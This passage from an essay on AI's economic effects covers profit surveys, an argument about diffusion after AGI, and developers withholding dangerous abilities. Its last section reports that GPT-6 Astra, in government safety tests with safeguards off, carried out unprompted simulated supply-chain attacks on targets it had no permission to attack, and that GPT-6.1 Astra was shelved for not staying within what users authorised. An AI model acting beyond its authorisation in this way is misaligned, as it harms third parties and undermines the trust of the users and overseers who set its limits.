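The effect on profits is less impressive. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit had stayed at 37%. This roughly fits David's history of electric motors in factories, since many firms may have adopted AI without reorganizing their work around it. It could also mean that the agents aren't yet good enough for work that affects profits, and we can't tell from a survey which explanation is right.

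Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, argues that slow diffusion would make little difference after a true AGI, which he defines as a system that can do every task any human can, including physical work through robots. He supposes that the economy's potential output then doubles every year, while actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap each year, a rate at which half of any fixed gap would take 20 years to close. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level and actual output only about 2.3 times, but actual output is growing quickly. It eventually settles at about a twenty-first of potential output and also doubles every year, which puts it only 4.4 years behind.

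The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a larger gap makes everyone adapt faster. Sometimes it does, because a manager who could double output will accept more disruption than one who could add 5%. But a regulator that needs three years of patient records before approving a treatment will need them however large the potential benefit. Cunningham's argument works better for firms that can be built around AI from the start than for hospitals and courts. It also applies only once a system can do everything, which none of the systems in these surveys can.

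### Abilities held back on purpose

A developer can also keep a system, or part of one, out of use because it is dangerous. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety rules. It began releasing the model two days later, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get full access. OpenAI says it plans to widen access gradually.

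Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute suggest that the restricted ability is real. The institute ran an early version of Astra with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, without being asked, the model completed a simulated attack through a supplier's software on targets it had no permission to attack, according to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

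This kind of outside test matters because a developer's decision to withhold a system is weak evidence of what the system can do. The developer may benefit from claiming that its product is too powerful to release. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would misuse it. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

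Astra's hacking functions still count as an ability under Morris and colleagues' principle of judging a system's potential instead of its deployment. The price of the public version can't be used to judge these functions, because ordinary customers can't buy full access to them at any price.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case because the fault that kept it out of use was also a fault in its performance. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model didn't reliably stay within what its users had authorised. An accountant who kept opening other clients' files would likewise be bad at the job, however good the tax returns were. The delay was short, since OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. Either its engineers had fixed the problem in the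 newer model or the company had decided that what remained was tolerable.
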